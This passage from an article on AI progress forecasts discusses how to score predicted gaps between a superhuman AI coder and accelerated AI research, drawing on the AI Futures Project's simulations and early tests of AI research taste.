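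All these scores are for forecasts of dates. A forecast of a gap can be scored only after both milestones have happened, and AI has not reached the final milestone in any row of the table. Faster progress than expected on a benchmark also does not show that the gaps will be short. Developers might beat a forecast because they spent more on chips and training than anyone expected, which would make both milestones arrive earlier without shortening the gap between them. The April revision of the AI Futures Project's medians followed this pattern.

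Early success at coding may still be indirect evidence for a short gap. In the AI Futures Project's December simulations, taste alone produced an acceleration at least as steep as AI 2027's in 17 per cent of all cases, and in 35 per cent of those where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. This inference relies on the model's link between the two, which Kokotajlo has doubts about. He thinks that if automation comes late, progress could be extremely fast once it starts, because companies will have accumulated far more chips by then.

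Tests of research taste could give more direct evidence before either milestone arrives. The summer update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks with checkable answers. Long gaps would become less likely if later models soon learned several times as much from each experiment as the best people do. If they instead stayed near human level for years, the loop behind the shortest forecasts would look much weaker.
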